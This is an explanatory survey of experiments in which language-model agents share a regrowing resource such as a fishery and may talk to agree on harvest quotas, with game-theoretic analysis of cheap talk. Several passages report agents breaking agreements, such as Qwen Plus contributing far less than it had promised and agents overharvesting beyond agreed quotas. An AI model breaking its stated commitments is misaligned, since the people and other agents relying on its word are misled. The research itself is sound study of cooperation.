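# Communication and negotiated quotas among language-model agents sharing a common resource

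## The harvesting game and what talk could change in it

A large language model is a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. Researchers turn such a model into an agent by giving it a role, a memory and a set of actions to choose from, and they can place several agents in one simulated world to see how the group behaves. In some of these experiments, the agents share a resource that regrows, such as the fish in a lake, and can talk between harvests. They can agree on a quota, the amount each may take in a round, but nothing in the simulation forces them to keep to it.

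The agents face a commons dilemma, in which each user gains by taking more of a shared resource but all lose if everyone does. This is a type of social dilemma, which Lettieri and Vestoso define in *Simulating the Core Dynamics of a Social Dilemma* as a situation where each person earns more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the others do, yet everyone does better if all cooperate than if all defect. Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay *The Tragedy of the Commons* made the commons dilemma famous with the example of herders on an open pasture. Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) is the standard work on how real communities have escaped it by making their own rules.

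### One month at the lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, short for Governance of the Commons Simulation, which most later work in this area reuses or modifies. In its main scenario, five agents running on the same language model fish in a lake that starts at its capacity of 100 tons of fish.

Each month begins with a harvest, in which each of the five agents privately names an amount between 0 and 100 tons. The program carries out their choices at the same time. If the agents ask for more than the lake holds, the program hands out the fish one ton at a time at random until the lake is empty. The agents then receive a report of how much each one took, and a discussion phase follows in which they talk freely in ordinary language. At the end of the month the remaining fish double, up to a ceiling of 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it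 collapses and nobody can fish again.

The instructions tell each agent that it will earn a thousand dollars per ton and that its goal is to optimise its income "in the long run over many months". They give no end date, although the simulation stops after twelve months. Piatti and colleagues wrote the instructions to avoid priming the models towards greed or cooperation. The instructions are not quite neutral about talk, though, because they tell the agents that they can use the conversation to negotiate and to influence what the others do next month.

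GovSim has two more scenarios. In one, shepherds send flocks to a common pasture, where each flock eats a hectare of grass. In the other, factory owners share a river, and each pallet of widgets pollutes 1% of the water. The regrowth is mathematically equivalent in all three scenarios, and *Theory of Scene* (2026), a later paper that reuses the game, describes them as the same arithmetic in three framings. The models' results still differed between them. GPT-4-turbo, one of the stronger models of early 2024, sustained the lake in all five of its runs, the pasture in none and the river in one. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because it has only one quantity to track, whereas the pasture has both sheep and grass. If so, a run may fail as easily because a model misunderstood the scenario as because it was greedy.

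### How much the lake can bear

Write h(t) for the stock at the start of month t and g for regrowth, which here means doubling up to the ceiling of 100. The sustainability threshold is

f(t) = max{x : g(h(t) − x) ≥ h(t)},

the largest total harvest x in a round that leaves the next round's stock no smaller than this round's. With 100 tons in the lake, a harvest of x leaves 100 − x, which doubles to 200 − 2x. That is at least 100 as long as x is no more than 50. So the group can take 50 tons a month from a full lake, or 10 tons each, for as long as it likes.

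When the stock is lower, the threshold is half of it. With 80 tons the group can take 40, and the 40 left doubles back to 80. That harvest maintains the stock but doesn't refill the lake. To refill it, the agents must leave 50 tons in the water, so they can take only 30, or 6 each. A group that has overfished once could therefore defend either limit, but the formula gives only the higher one.

### Why taking more pays

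Suppose the lake is full and four agents take 10 tons each, while the fifth takes 20. The total is 60, the remaining 40 tons double, and the next month opens with 80. The agents can then cut their catch enough to refill the lake, or they can hold it at 80 and share the smaller yield.

| What the agents do over two months | The one who took 20 | Each of the others | Whole group | Stock at the start of month 3 |
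|---|---|---|---|---|
| All take 10 in both months | 20 (no one deviates) | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| One takes 20, then all take 6 | 26 | 16 | 90 | 100 |
| One takes 20, then all take 8 | 28 | 18 | 100 | 80 |

If the group refills the lake, the deviator gains 6 tons, each of the others loses 4, and the group loses 10 overall. If the group holds the lake at 80 tons, its loss does not show in the first two months, but after that the lake yields 40 tons a month instead of 50.

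The deviator can also repeat the move. An agent that takes 20 tons whenever the lake is full, then joins the others in taking 6 the next month, ends a twelve-month run with 156 tons, against 96 for each of its neighbours. The stock recovers each time, so this remains profitable unless the other agents refuse to keep restoring it on equal terms.

If all five agents reason like the deviator and ask for 20 tons in the first month, they empty the lake, and each has only those 20 tons for the entire run. They would finish the year with 120 tons each by taking 10 tons apiece every month.

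### Scoring a run

Piatti and colleagues use six measures because no single number is enough to describe a game in which the agents' interests partly align and partly conflict. Five of the measures are straightforward, and the two extreme cases show their range.

| Measure | Definition | All take 20 in month 1 | All take 10 for 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival time | Months, at most 12, before the resource collapses | 1 | 12 |
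| Survival rate | Share of runs in which the resource lasts all 12 months | 0% | 100% |
| Gain | Tons per agent over the whole run | 20 | 120 |
| Efficiency | Total harvest as a percentage of 12 × 50 = 600 tons | 16.7% | 100% |
| Equality | 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality, of the agents' gains | 100% | 100% |

A group can preserve the resource without harvesting it efficiently. In the 2024 fishery runs, both GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o had a survival rate of 100%, but GPT-4-turbo's agents gained 108.8 tons each and GPT-4o's only 71.4. The GPT-4o groups saved the lake partly by leaving many fish uncaught. High scores can also hide exploitation. The agent that takes 20 tons every other month still leaves the group with a survival rate of 100%, an efficiency of 90% and an equality of about 91%. Papers also calculate gain differently. *Theory of Scene* adds up the harvests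 of all agents, so its ceiling for five agents would be 600 rather than 120.

Over-usage, the sixth measure, is harder to pin down. It is the percentage of harvest decisions that exceed the sustainable amount, and the printed formula compares one agent's catch with f(t):

o = (number of catches with rᵢ(t) > f(t)) / (number of agents × survival time).

Yet f(t) is defined as the limit for the whole group. If that definition is taken literally, an agent could take 49 tons from a full lake without counting as overusing it. Other parts of the paper suggest that the threshold is one agent's share. In one experiment, Piatti and colleagues gave the agents a hint about the threshold, and the printed hints for the pasture and the river put it at 10. For the agent that takes 20 tons every other month, over-usage is 0% measured against the group's limit and 10% measured against the individual share.

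The published scores fit neither reading of the formula. Claude-3 Haiku's agents emptied the lake in the first month of every fishery run, so each run contained five decisions and the formula can produce only 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%. But the results table gives 35.71%, with no variation between runs. Anyone who needs the exact measure has to take it from the code that Piatti and colleagues released.

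Later work has the same problem. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) repeats the formula as printed and makes over-usage a quarter of its overall score. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), which gives one agent power over the others, counts an agent as overusing when it exceeds its fair share of the sustainable budget. Over-usage is still useful for comparing two conditions within one paper, but comparing it across papers is risky.

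GPT-4o did best of the fifteen models that Piatti and colleagues tested in 2024, with a survival rate of 53.3% (eight of fifteen runs) over the three scenarios. Each model had only five runs per scenario, so a single run changes a scenario's survival rate by 20 points.

The game is still not trivial for newer models. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, ran the same fishery dynamics with eight of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3. When the lake's capacity stayed at 100 and the agents could talk but not pass binding rules, in 72.5% of 40 runs the fishery lasted all twelve rounds with at least one agent still in it.

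These figures are not directly comparable with the 2024 series, because Rehm added a need to eat. Each agent requires seven units per round and drops out permanently if its catch and savings fall short. Only 52.5% of the runs lasted to the end without any agent starving. Under this rule, the repair harvest of 6 tons would leave every agent one unit short, so a group needs savings before it can make up for earlier overharvesting.

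### What a promise is worth in theory

The messages in the discussion phase are what economists call cheap talk, meaning that they are free to send and bind nobody. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) ask when such messages should change what people do. They argue that cheap talk can sometimes be credible but does not reliably lead to an efficient outcome.

Their test for whether a statement of intention deserves belief has two parts. A message is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true and only then. It is self-committing if the speaker, once believed, has a reason to do what the message announced. If someone wants to be where her friend is and tells him which restaurant she is heading for, her message passes both parts.

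A promise to cooperate in a one-shot dilemma fails both. In Farrell and Rabin's version of the prisoner's dilemma, Susan and Roberto each choose high or low effort in a joint project. They earn 7 each if both work hard and 6 each if both slack. If only one slacks, the slacker earns 8 and the other earns 5. Suppose Susan promises to work hard. She wants Roberto to work hard whatever she plans to do, so he can't infer her plans from her promise. If he believes her and works hard, she earns 8 by slacking but only 7 by keeping her word. Low effort is still the better choice for each of them, whatever either has said.

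A single month at the lake has the same structure, and the whole year would too if the agents knew which month was last. In month 12 there is nothing left to save for, so selfish agents would divide whatever was in the lake. In month 11 an agent could leave a ton in the water to grow into two tons at most, but it could expect only a fifth of those, or 0.4 tons, so it would do better to take the ton now. The same calculation then applies to month 10, and so on back to the first month. Selfish agents who knew the end date and could follow this reasoning would empty the lake in the first month, however much they had talked.

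GovSim's instructions give the agents no end date, so talk could change how they play. Farrell and Rabin give the example of two firms that compete every month. One tells the other, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." Farrell and Rabin read this as proposing what economists call a trigger strategy, in which both firms hold back until one cheats and then compete permanently. If the firms care enough about future profits, this plan is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by departing from it alone.

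At the lake, the plan would be for everyone to take 10 tons a month until a harvest report shows that someone took more, after which everyone takes all they can get. An agent that breaks the plan can take at most 60 tons, which is everything the other four leave, and doing so ends the fishery. Sixty tons equals six months of harvests at 10 tons, so breaking the plan yields more only if the agent expects the game to last less than six months. If another month follows each month with probability p, keeping to 10 tons yields 10/(1 − p) tons on average, which is at least 60 when p is 5/6 or more.

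The threat matters more for deterring smaller breaches. After one agent has taken 20 tons, the lake still holds 80. If the others then empty it, the offender gets another 16 and ends with 36 tons, far less than a year of restraint would bring. But the four others also lose their livelihood, so they have a strong reason to forgive. If they forgive and everyone takes 6 tons to let the lake recover, the offender is 6 tons ahead and fishing continues. An agent that foresees this forgiveness has little to fear from a moderate breach.

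Restraint is also not the only equilibrium. If four agents each ask for 100 tons, the fifth saves nothing by holding back, so everyone grabbing is an equilibrium too. Talk can help a group settle on restraint. But Farrell and Rabin caution that a proposal to follow a trigger strategy is self-committing but usually not self-signaling, because a cheat also wants the others to believe it. At the lake, an agent that plans to grab gets 60 tons if its promise persuades the others to take only 10 each, and about 20 tons if they all grab as well, so it would make the same promise as an honest agent.

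The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded from a similar case that talk of this sort should have no effect. In his example, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch rabbits alone, and each wants the other to go for the stag whatever he plans to do himself. Farrell and Rabin take the argument seriously but still suspect that talk would do "a good deal" to help the hunters coordinate. They point out that antitrust law bars competitors from chatting about prices, and that experiments generally support the suspicion that such talk helps people coordinate.

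Theory therefore allows talk to work at the lake but does not predict that it will. Listeners can always rationally treat every message as noise. Talk can also become a quarrel over which good outcome to choose. An agent may accept that the group should take 50 tons and still argue that it should get 14 of them, and Farrell and Rabin warn that such bargaining can use up much of what the players would gain from agreement.

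### Calculation, coordination and commitment

If a group that talks does better than a silent one, the improvement could come from at least three different things.

When agents can talk, one of them can calculate the sustainable catch and tell the others. GovSim's rules never mention 50 tons or 10 tons. They give one worked example, in which the agents catch 30 tons out of 90 and the lake refills, and leave each agent to derive the limit. The hint experiment shows how much this calculation mattered to the 2024 models. Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a given amount. Survival time rose by four months on average, excluding cases already at the maximum. The hint contained no promise or threat, but it gave all five agents the same number, so some of the benefit may have come from their converging on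 it. *Theory of Scene*, which runs the game without a discussion phase, also omits the hint, on the ground that it would give the agents reasoning they should produce themselves.

Talk can also help the agents coordinate on one number. When the lake is full, 10 tons each is the obvious choice, but the choice is much less obvious after an agent has overfished. With 80 tons in the lake, one agent may want everyone to take 8 and hold the stock steady. Another may want everyone to take 6 so that the lake refills. A third may think the offender should sit out a month while the other four share the 30 tons. Each plan is sensible, but if the agents silently follow different ones, none will be carried out. According to cheap-talk theory, talk is most likely to help with this kind of problem, because an agent that wants a common plan has little reason to misstate its part in it.

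The third possibility is commitment, where agents keep a promise because they made it. The payoffs alone give them no reason to do this. Farrell and Rabin note that people who play the prisoner's dilemma for moderate stakes often behave as if mutual cooperation gave them something extra, so that each wants to cooperate if the other does. Whether language models behave similarly is an empirical question. If an agent's memory contains the sentence in which it accepted a quota of 10 tons, that sentence may or may not make the model more likely to answer "10" the following month.

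The logs of a run can help distinguish failures of calculation, coordination and commitment. Suppose the agents agree on 15 tons each and keep their word. They take 75 tons in the first month, the remaining 25 double to 50, and the agents empty the lake in the second month. This is a failure of calculation, because the quota they agreed on was too high. If the harvests scatter around several reasonable numbers and the agents had not agreed on any of them, coordination was missing. If an agent harvests more than the quota it agreed to, the failure is one of commitment.

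Averages over whole runs are much less informative. The usual test is an ablation, which removes one component to measure what it contributed, but removing the discussion phase takes away all three kinds of help at once. Piatti and colleagues found more overuse when the agents could not talk. Those agents may not have known the right amount to harvest, or they may have lacked a shared plan or a promise to keep, and the rise in overuse would look the same in each case.

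## Choosing how the agents may talk

GovSim's discussion phase is one way of letting agents talk. An experimenter can also limit how much each agent may write, move the conversation to before the harvest, let some agents hear only part of it, or hide each agent's harvest from the others. These choices affect what the agents can agree on and how much of the agreement they can still access when they next harvest.

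### From the harvest report to the next harvest

Piatti and colleagues set the discussion in a restaurant, where the fishery's five agents, John, Kate, Jack, Emma and Luke, join a group chat. A moderator called the mayor opens it by reporting how much each agent caught, for example 10 tons each. One agent then receives a prompt containing the rules, its own memories and the conversation so far, and writes what it would say next. It must also state whether its reply ends the conversation and, if not, who should speak next.

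The printed prompt doesn't guarantee every agent a turn. Two agents could agree on a limit, and one of them could then end the conversation before the other three had spoken.

Afterwards each agent receives the whole conversation again and writes down, in a full sentence and from its own perspective, anything it needs to remember for planning. In response to another prompt, it draws general insights from its memories. The agent then receives a harvest prompt with the rules, the date and its key memories, but not the conversation, and states how many tons it will catch.

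An agreement therefore reaches the next harvest only through each agent's notes on it. Piatti and colleagues print two notes from John's memory as an example. One records that the community agreed on a maximum of 10 tons per person, and the other is a reminder to think about Jack's proposed lake conservation fund. If John had kept only the note about the fund, the next harvest prompt would have contained no quota, even though John took part in the conversation that set one.

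The wording of a note matters too. "The community agreed" records a group decision but not John's own promise to follow it. A maximum of 10 tons suits a full lake, but the note includes no guidance for a month that starts with 80 tons.

Sometimes the agents' conversation gives them little to record. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) includes a run in which Luke, running on GPT-4o-mini, took 20 tons while four agents running on DeepSeek-V3 took 10 each. John asked about the catch and suggested discussing a plan for the next month. Luke agreed that they should "definitely" make one, but at that point nobody had named a figure.

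Anyone judging a run should therefore read the notes as well as the conversation. An agent that takes 20 tons when its note contains a quota of 10 has broken the agreement, but if the note never mentioned the quota, the same catch may only show that the agreement wasn't passed on to the agent when it chose how much to take.

A shared record would prevent this kind of loss. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), two agents repeatedly choose whether to attack each other, and both see a log of all public messages so far before each later decision. A similar log at the lake would give all five agents the same wording of the quota. It would also make every prompt longer, which would raise the cost of a run. Piatti and colleagues estimated that a twelve-month run with GPT-4 cost about $30 in 2024.

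### Free conversation, fixed forms and single words

Free conversation lets agents work out the limit, bargain over shares and explain why they took too much, but someone must then interpret what they agreed. Piatti and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo sort the agents' utterances into eight categories. When one of the researchers checked 100 of them by hand, the researcher's labels matched the model's only 72% of the time.

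A structured announcement, such as a field in which each agent enters its planned catch, is much easier to compare with the harvest than free talk is. It also requires agents to state a plan, which they may leave out when they talk freely. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) compared groups of people with groups of model agents and found that talk helped both, but neither kind of group naturally used its messages to form commitments and confirm them. However, an agent can't use a fixed form to propose an exception or explain a miscalculation.

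In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2026) tested a one-word channel, about the narrowest possible, in a four-player Stag Hunt. Each player chooses to hunt a stag or a hare. If all four hunt the stag, they earn 10 points each. If anyone hunts a hare, the stag hunters earn nothing and each hare hunter earns 3. In groups of four different models, including Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3, the cooperation rate was 0% without communication and 48.3% when each player could broadcast one word before choosing. "Stag" made up 73% of messages in cooperative rounds. Words like "together" worked less well, and Madmoun and Lahlou's explanation is that such words don't name the action.

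The 48.3% may be only half the true rate. In a second setting, with two pairs of related models, the results table gives 50.0% cooperation when the agents could talk. But those agents averaged 30.0 points in a three-round game, with no variation, which is possible only if they all hunted the stag in every round. The paper's appendix also reports their cooperation as 100%. If the table also halved the rate for the mixed groups, the correct figure would be about 97%.

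Either way, the experiment shows that one word can help models coordinate, but not that they will keep a promise when breaking it would earn them more points. A player who expects the other three to hunt the stag earns 10 points by joining them and only 3 by hunting a hare, so keeping to the announcement is the better choice once the others believe it.

The speaker has no reason to lie either, because a hare hunter earns 3 points whatever the others do. This makes the game more favorable to communication than Aumann's version, where each hunter wants the other to hunt the stag whatever they plan to do themselves. At the lake, saying "ten" might help the group settle on a number, but each agent would still be tempted to exceed it.

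Madmoun and Lahlou also tested communication in a game with this temptation. In a public goods game, players decide how much to pay into a common pool, which the program multiplies and divides equally among them. This resembles a commons dilemma, but players choose what to give instead of what to take, and there is no stock to deplete. Four players received 20 tokens in each round, and the multiplier was 1.6, so a player got back only 0.4 of each token they contributed. After seeing the contributions, players could also pay to fine one another.

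In a game that also allowed fines, talk raised contributions from 48% to 71%, but average earnings fell from 184.4 tokens to 127.5. According to Madmoun and Lahlou, earnings fell because agents who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment.

With the multiplier raised to 4, contributions went from 55% without talk to 100% with it. That result is weaker than it looks because, with four players, anyone who contributes a token gets a full token back, so a player loses nothing by contributing and the dilemma disappears. The reported earnings are also puzzling. Full contributions over ten rounds should give each player 800 tokens, but the paper reports 480. A gap that large would require very heavy spending on fines, even though every agent was contributing everything.

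### Steadier behaviour is not always better behaviour

One sentence per round leaves room for a reason as well as a signal. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, tested this with four small open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download and run, of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Pairs of agents played ten rounds of one of four games:

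- the Prisoner's Dilemma
- a two-player Stag Hunt
- Snowdrift, where an agent does best by defecting against a cooperator but should cooperate with a defector
- Harmony, where cooperating is always the better choice.

The researchers presented each game in six settings, such as business or a team, and measured how often an agent changed its action from one round to the next. Across the 96 combinations of model, game and setting, the average rate fell from 63.8% without messages to 18.9% with them. Messages made agents significantly more likely to repeat their actions in 71 combinations and less likely in five, all of which had a social or team setting.

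But an agent can be perfectly persistent without cooperating, for example by defecting in all ten rounds or by taking 20 tons from the lake every month for as long as it can. In these games, the share of rounds in which both agents cooperated was also higher with messages, by 26 to 30 percentage points depending on the game.

Much of the steadying effect of messages came from two models. Without messages, Qwen 2.5 7B changed its action at every opportunity in 91.5% of its runs, and Granite 3.3 8B did so in 83.2%. They alternated like this even in Harmony, where agents never have a reason to defect. Messages cut their switching by 83.2 and 73.5 points respectively, compared with only 14.5 points for Gemma 2 9B and 8.3 for Falcon 3 7B. The large average effect therefore partly reflects messages interrupting a habit of small models that larger ones may not share.

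Some of the benefit may not depend on what the messages say. Lorè and colleagues replayed recorded games and changed only the latest message. Compared with no message, the partner's real message lowered Qwen's expected switching by 12.9 points, and irrelevant filler text lowered it by 7.4. For Falcon, the filler worked about as well as the real message. But when they presented the filler as the partner's words, Qwen's expected switching rose by 8.2 points. A commons experiment that compares talk with silence would benefit from a third condition in which the agents receive text of similar length that contains no proposal or promise.

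The effect of a message also depended on what the partner had just done. Compared with a message about mutual benefit, a selfish message made Gemma's expected switching 11.9 points higher after the partner had cooperated, but 24.3 points lower after the partner had defected. The same promise could therefore have a different effect in the month after a breach.

### When to talk and who speaks next

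GovSim's agents talk only after they have harvested, so discussion cannot affect the first month's harvest. Among the 2024 models, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Mistral-7B and Claude-3 Haiku emptied the resource at that first harvest in every run, so their scores are evidence of how they harvest without talking first, not of how well they negotiate.

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) changes the order by starting its version of the fishery with a round in which agents can send public messages but cannot harvest, so they can try to agree on a quota before anyone fishes. One advantage of the original order is that the first harvest shows what each agent does before the others have influenced it, which gives every run a small no-talk comparison.

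If the agents talk only once, the experimenter can see whether an agreement lasts without reminders. But a single agreement may not suit a changing lake. Suppose the agents agree on 10 tons each, and one overharvest leaves the lake at 80 tons. If they all keep taking 10, the stock falls to 60 and then to 20, and the third harvest empties it. Agents that talk every month can lower the quota after the first shortfall. They can also reopen a settled quota, which gives any agent that dislikes it another chance to bargain.

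The setup must also determine who speaks next. Piatti and colleagues describe a moderator that chooses the next speaker based on the flow of the conversation, so that an agent asked a direct question can answer it. In the prompt they print, however, the current speaker chooses.

*TeamGym* (2026), a test environment for team decisions, offers five communication structures, two of which have a coordinator that can choose who speaks. If the current speaker is supposed to name a successor but gives no valid name, the next participant in a fixed order takes the turn.

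A fixed speaking order would guarantee every agent a say, but Luke might have to wait for three other agents to speak before answering a question. A coordinator can give every agent a turn and still let Luke answer promptly. If the coordinator is a language model, however, its choices of who speaks next can steer the negotiation, so the experiment tests the coordinator as well as the group.

Procedures like these depend on agents producing output that the program can read. *Social Priors* (2026), which still uses the five-agent fishery with discussion, found format failures and then gave every model 100 steps of extra training in making correctly formatted requests to software before comparing the models. Without a precaution like this, researchers could mistake a formatting error for a failure to cooperate.

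### What the agents know about the last harvest

Agents can discuss one another's catches only if they know them. GovSim's moderator can announce every catch by name or withhold the report, and Piatti and colleagues suggest withholding it to study trust and deception. A report by name lets the group ask Luke why he took 20 tons, and singling him out may itself change behaviour. Reporting only the total protects individuals but gives the group less to act on. If all five agents promised to take 10 tons each and the total is 60, they know that somebody broke the agreement but not who.

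Even without the report, the agents can sometimes work out the group's total catch from the stock, which they still see. If a full lake opens the next month at 80 tons, the group must have taken 60. But they can't work out the total when the lake refills, because it returns to 100 tons after any catch of up to 50. The agents can therefore detect a large breach from the stock but may miss a small one, for instance when one agent takes 14 tons and another takes 6.

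Public goods experiments offer some options in between. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), seven agents cannot talk, but they see what each participant contributed. The program gives everyone a new identifier in every round, so an agent can see that someone gave little but cannot follow that player from one round to the next. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) varies whether contributions are public or anonymous in groups of ten. The agents in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) cannot talk, and they see only what a network passes to them.

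In GovSim, the mayor's report opens the conversation, so skipping the discussion phase could remove the report too. *Theory of Scene* avoids this by removing the conversation while still showing each agent what all the others harvested in earlier rounds. To measure the effects of reporting and talking separately, an experiment would need four conditions, with talk and silence each tested with and without a report.

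### Who hears a message

Public messages suit an agreement that binds the whole group, because everyone hears the same proposal. Private messages let agents make side deals or question an offender discreetly. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compares these channels in a public goods game. Five copies of the same model played twenty rounds, with 20 tokens per agent each round and a multiplier of 1.6. The researchers ran the game with six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

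Averaged over the six models, cooperation was 59% when agents could not communicate and 70% when they could only write privately to one recipient at a time. It reached 92% with public messages, whether or not agents could also write privately. Even with both channels, Qwen Plus was the least cooperative of the six, at 62%. In that condition, after about a fifth of its messages that contained a promise, it contributed much less than it had said it would.

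Gemini did worse with private messages (31.5%) than with none (55.5%). Seyedin and colleagues argue that private channels invite side deals and unenforceable promises, while public messages create norms that the agents follow. Private talk may have helped so little overall simply because a group finds it hard to agree on a number when each message reaches only one of four other agents.

The cooperation percentages are a rough measure because an agent counts as cooperating if it contributes even one token out of 20. Claude's rate was already 100% without communication, when it contributed only 10 tokens, so the rate could not rise when public talk doubled its contribution to 20.

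Each condition also had only five runs, and the paper gives no measure of how much they varied. Seyedin and colleagues report the condition without talk or a manager in two experiments, and Gemini's cooperation was 96% in one and 55.5% in the other, which suggests that the runs varied a lot. Gemini's 24-point drop under private messages is smaller than that gap and could easily be noise. The difference between silence and public talk is harder to dismiss, particularly for Grok, whose cooperation rose from 4.5% to 95%.

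The timing of the messages is also unclear. In the paper's description, agents communicate before they decide what to contribute, but in its abbreviated prompt, they give the message and the contribution in the same reply. If the experiment worked that way, a message could influence the other agents only from the next round.

Letting agents talk only to their neighbours makes it even harder to agree on a common quota. If the five fishermen stood in a ring, John's proposal would reach two of the others directly, and the remaining two would hear of it only if someone passed it on. This restriction may be more realistic for large groups, where nobody can follow every conversation. It also lets an experimenter observe how a proposed quota changes as agents pass it on.

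*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) uses a four-player coordination game in which one-word messages go to everyone, to neighbours in a ring, or through a central player. In one version the agents know that some messages are hidden from them, and in another they don't. Comparing the two should show whether the harm comes from missing messages or from knowing that they are missing. But the version that tells agents about the hidden messages also asks them to consider what unseen players might have said and whether it is safe to cooperate, which could by itself make them more cautious.

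## Turning the resource limit into a quota for each agent

A group can agree not to overfish and still empty the lake, because each agent must enter a number at the next harvest and the agreement doesn't specify one. To agree on a quota, one agent has to work out how much the group can take, divide it among the five agents and persuade the others. They must repeat the calculation whenever the stock changes.

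### From 49 tons to a limit of 40

Piatti and colleagues print the opening of one such negotiation, from a fishery run with GPT-4. The mayor reports that Jack caught 9 tons and the other four agents caught 10 each. John adds this up to 49 tons and works out that the lake will refill. He still worries that the stock will shrink if anyone catches more, so he suggests a collective limit without naming a figure. Kate proposes 40 tons a month for the whole group and asks what the others think.

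John's arithmetic is right. The 51 tons left in the lake would double to 102, just above the ceiling, so the group could have taken only one more ton without shrinking the stock. Kate's limit is 10 tons below the most the group can sustainably take from a full lake. Split equally, it allows each agent 8 tons a month, or 96 tons over twelve months instead of 120, for an efficiency of 80%.

Kate never mentions 8 tons, though, so each agent still has to work out its own share. If an agent's notes included the limit of 40 tons but not that it covered all five agents, the agent could enter 40 at the next harvest and think it was complying.

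The lower limit gives some protection against overfishing. If the quota is 10 tons and one agent exceeds it by 10, the lake starts the next month with 80 tons. If the quota is 8 tons and one agent exceeds it by 10, the group has taken 50 tons in total and the lake refills. But the group catches less every month under the lower limit, whether or not anyone overfishes.

Suppose the group always repairs the damage by taking only 30 tons in the month after a breach. If one agent overfished by 10 tons every second month, the total catch would be 90 tons every two months under either quota. If breaches were rarer, the higher quota would yield more. Kate's lower limit therefore reduces the catch of a group that reliably adjusts its quota after a breach, and is more useful for a group that doesn't.

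### When survival hides under-use

GPT-4o's fishery groups were more cautious than Kate. They always kept the fish stock from collapsing, but each agent caught an average of only 71.36 tons out of a possible 120, or about 6 tons a month.

An average of 6 tons could mean that the agents took 6 tons each from a full lake, or that they let the stock fall to 60 tons, where 6 tons each is the most they can take without shrinking it further. The reported over-usage of 0.35% suggests the first, although the measure has the problems described earlier. When the prompt stated the sustainable amount, the same model's agents gained 117.2 tons each, so they probably held back because they were unsure of the limit.

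Piatti and colleagues report that GPT-4-turbo tended to argue for limits below the sustainable one, but they don't say this of GPT-4o. Yet in the fishery, GPT-4-turbo's agents caught far more than GPT-4o's. GPT-4-turbo's agents may have taken more than they recommended, or the observation about low limits may describe the other scenarios better.

A newer model shows the same pattern more clearly. In Rehm's version of the fishery, where each agent needs seven units of food per round, GPT-5.4 Mini's groups survived every run when the lake's capacity stayed at 100. All agents caught the same amount, and their efficiency was exactly 70%, which equals 7 tons per agent in every round. The agents seem to have adopted the food requirement as their quota and ignored the other 15 tons the lake could supply.

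This quota was safe only while the capacity stayed at 100. In another version, Rehm lowered the capacity over several rounds to 65. A lake of that size can supply 32.5 tons a round, but five agents need 35. The group can just cover the later shortfall if it saves the surplus from the early rounds. GPT-5.4 Mini's groups all died out in round 8, with an efficiency of about 47%, which matches eight rounds at 35 tons. They had taken only what they needed while fish were plentiful, so they had nothing saved for the later rounds.

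Some recent models are less cautious. When agents could also pass binding laws and the capacity stayed at 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached an efficiency of 97.7% and Qwen 3.5 122B reached 100%.

### Why a quota must change with the stock

A quota of 10 tons is correct only for a full lake. If the lake holds S tons, each of the five agents can take S/10 tons to keep the stock steady, or (S − 50)/5 tons to let the lake refill in one month.

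| Stock at the start of the month | Quota that holds the stock | Quota that refills the lake | Next month's stock if all take 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 80 | 8 | 6 | 60 |
| 60 | 6 | 2 | 20 |
| 50 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows the collapse described earlier, in which one breach leaves 80 tons and everyone then returns to the old quota of 10. The agents exhaust the lake in month 4, although four of them keep to the agreement throughout and the fifth breaks it only once.

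Even a small breach has this effect if nobody revises the quota. If the agents take 51 tons in the first month and 50 tons every month after that, the gap between the stock and 100 tons doubles each month. The lake starts the second month at 98 tons, then falls to 96, 92, 84, 68 and 36, and the seventh month's catch empties it.

The best argument for Kate's limit is that a quota of 8 leaves more room for error. Under it, the lake recovers from any stock above 80 tons and holds steady at exactly 80, so the group can survive moderate breaches without recalculating.

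Recalculating is still better for the group's total catch. After a first month of 60 tons, these are the results of three different responses over the year:

| Response to the breach | Group's total catch over 12 months | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Keep taking 10 each | 180 | 30% |
| Take 8 each for the rest of the year | 500 | 83.3% |
| Take 6 each for one month, then 10 each | 590 | 98.3% |

If the group lets the lake refill, it catches 10 tons less in the second month than it would by holding the lake at 80. It makes up the difference in the third month and catches 10 tons more in every month after that.

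Papers disagree about which of these quotas to call sustainable. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, add elections to GovSim and define each agent's threshold as

ψ = max((Sρ − M)/(kρ), 0),

where S is the stock, ρ the growth factor, M the capacity and k the number of agents. With 80 tons, five agents and a stock that doubles, this gives 6 tons each, the amount that refills the lake. GovSim's formula gives 40 tons for the group, or 8 each. An agent that takes 8 tons is therefore within its share under one definition and overfishing under the other.

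Faulkner and colleagues also make the right quota impossible to know in advance, because the program draws the growth factor at random between 1 and 3 after each harvest. For eight agents and a full lake, the threshold is 6.25 tons each if the stock doubles, about 8.3 if it triples, and zero if it doesn't grow at all, so some caution is sensible.

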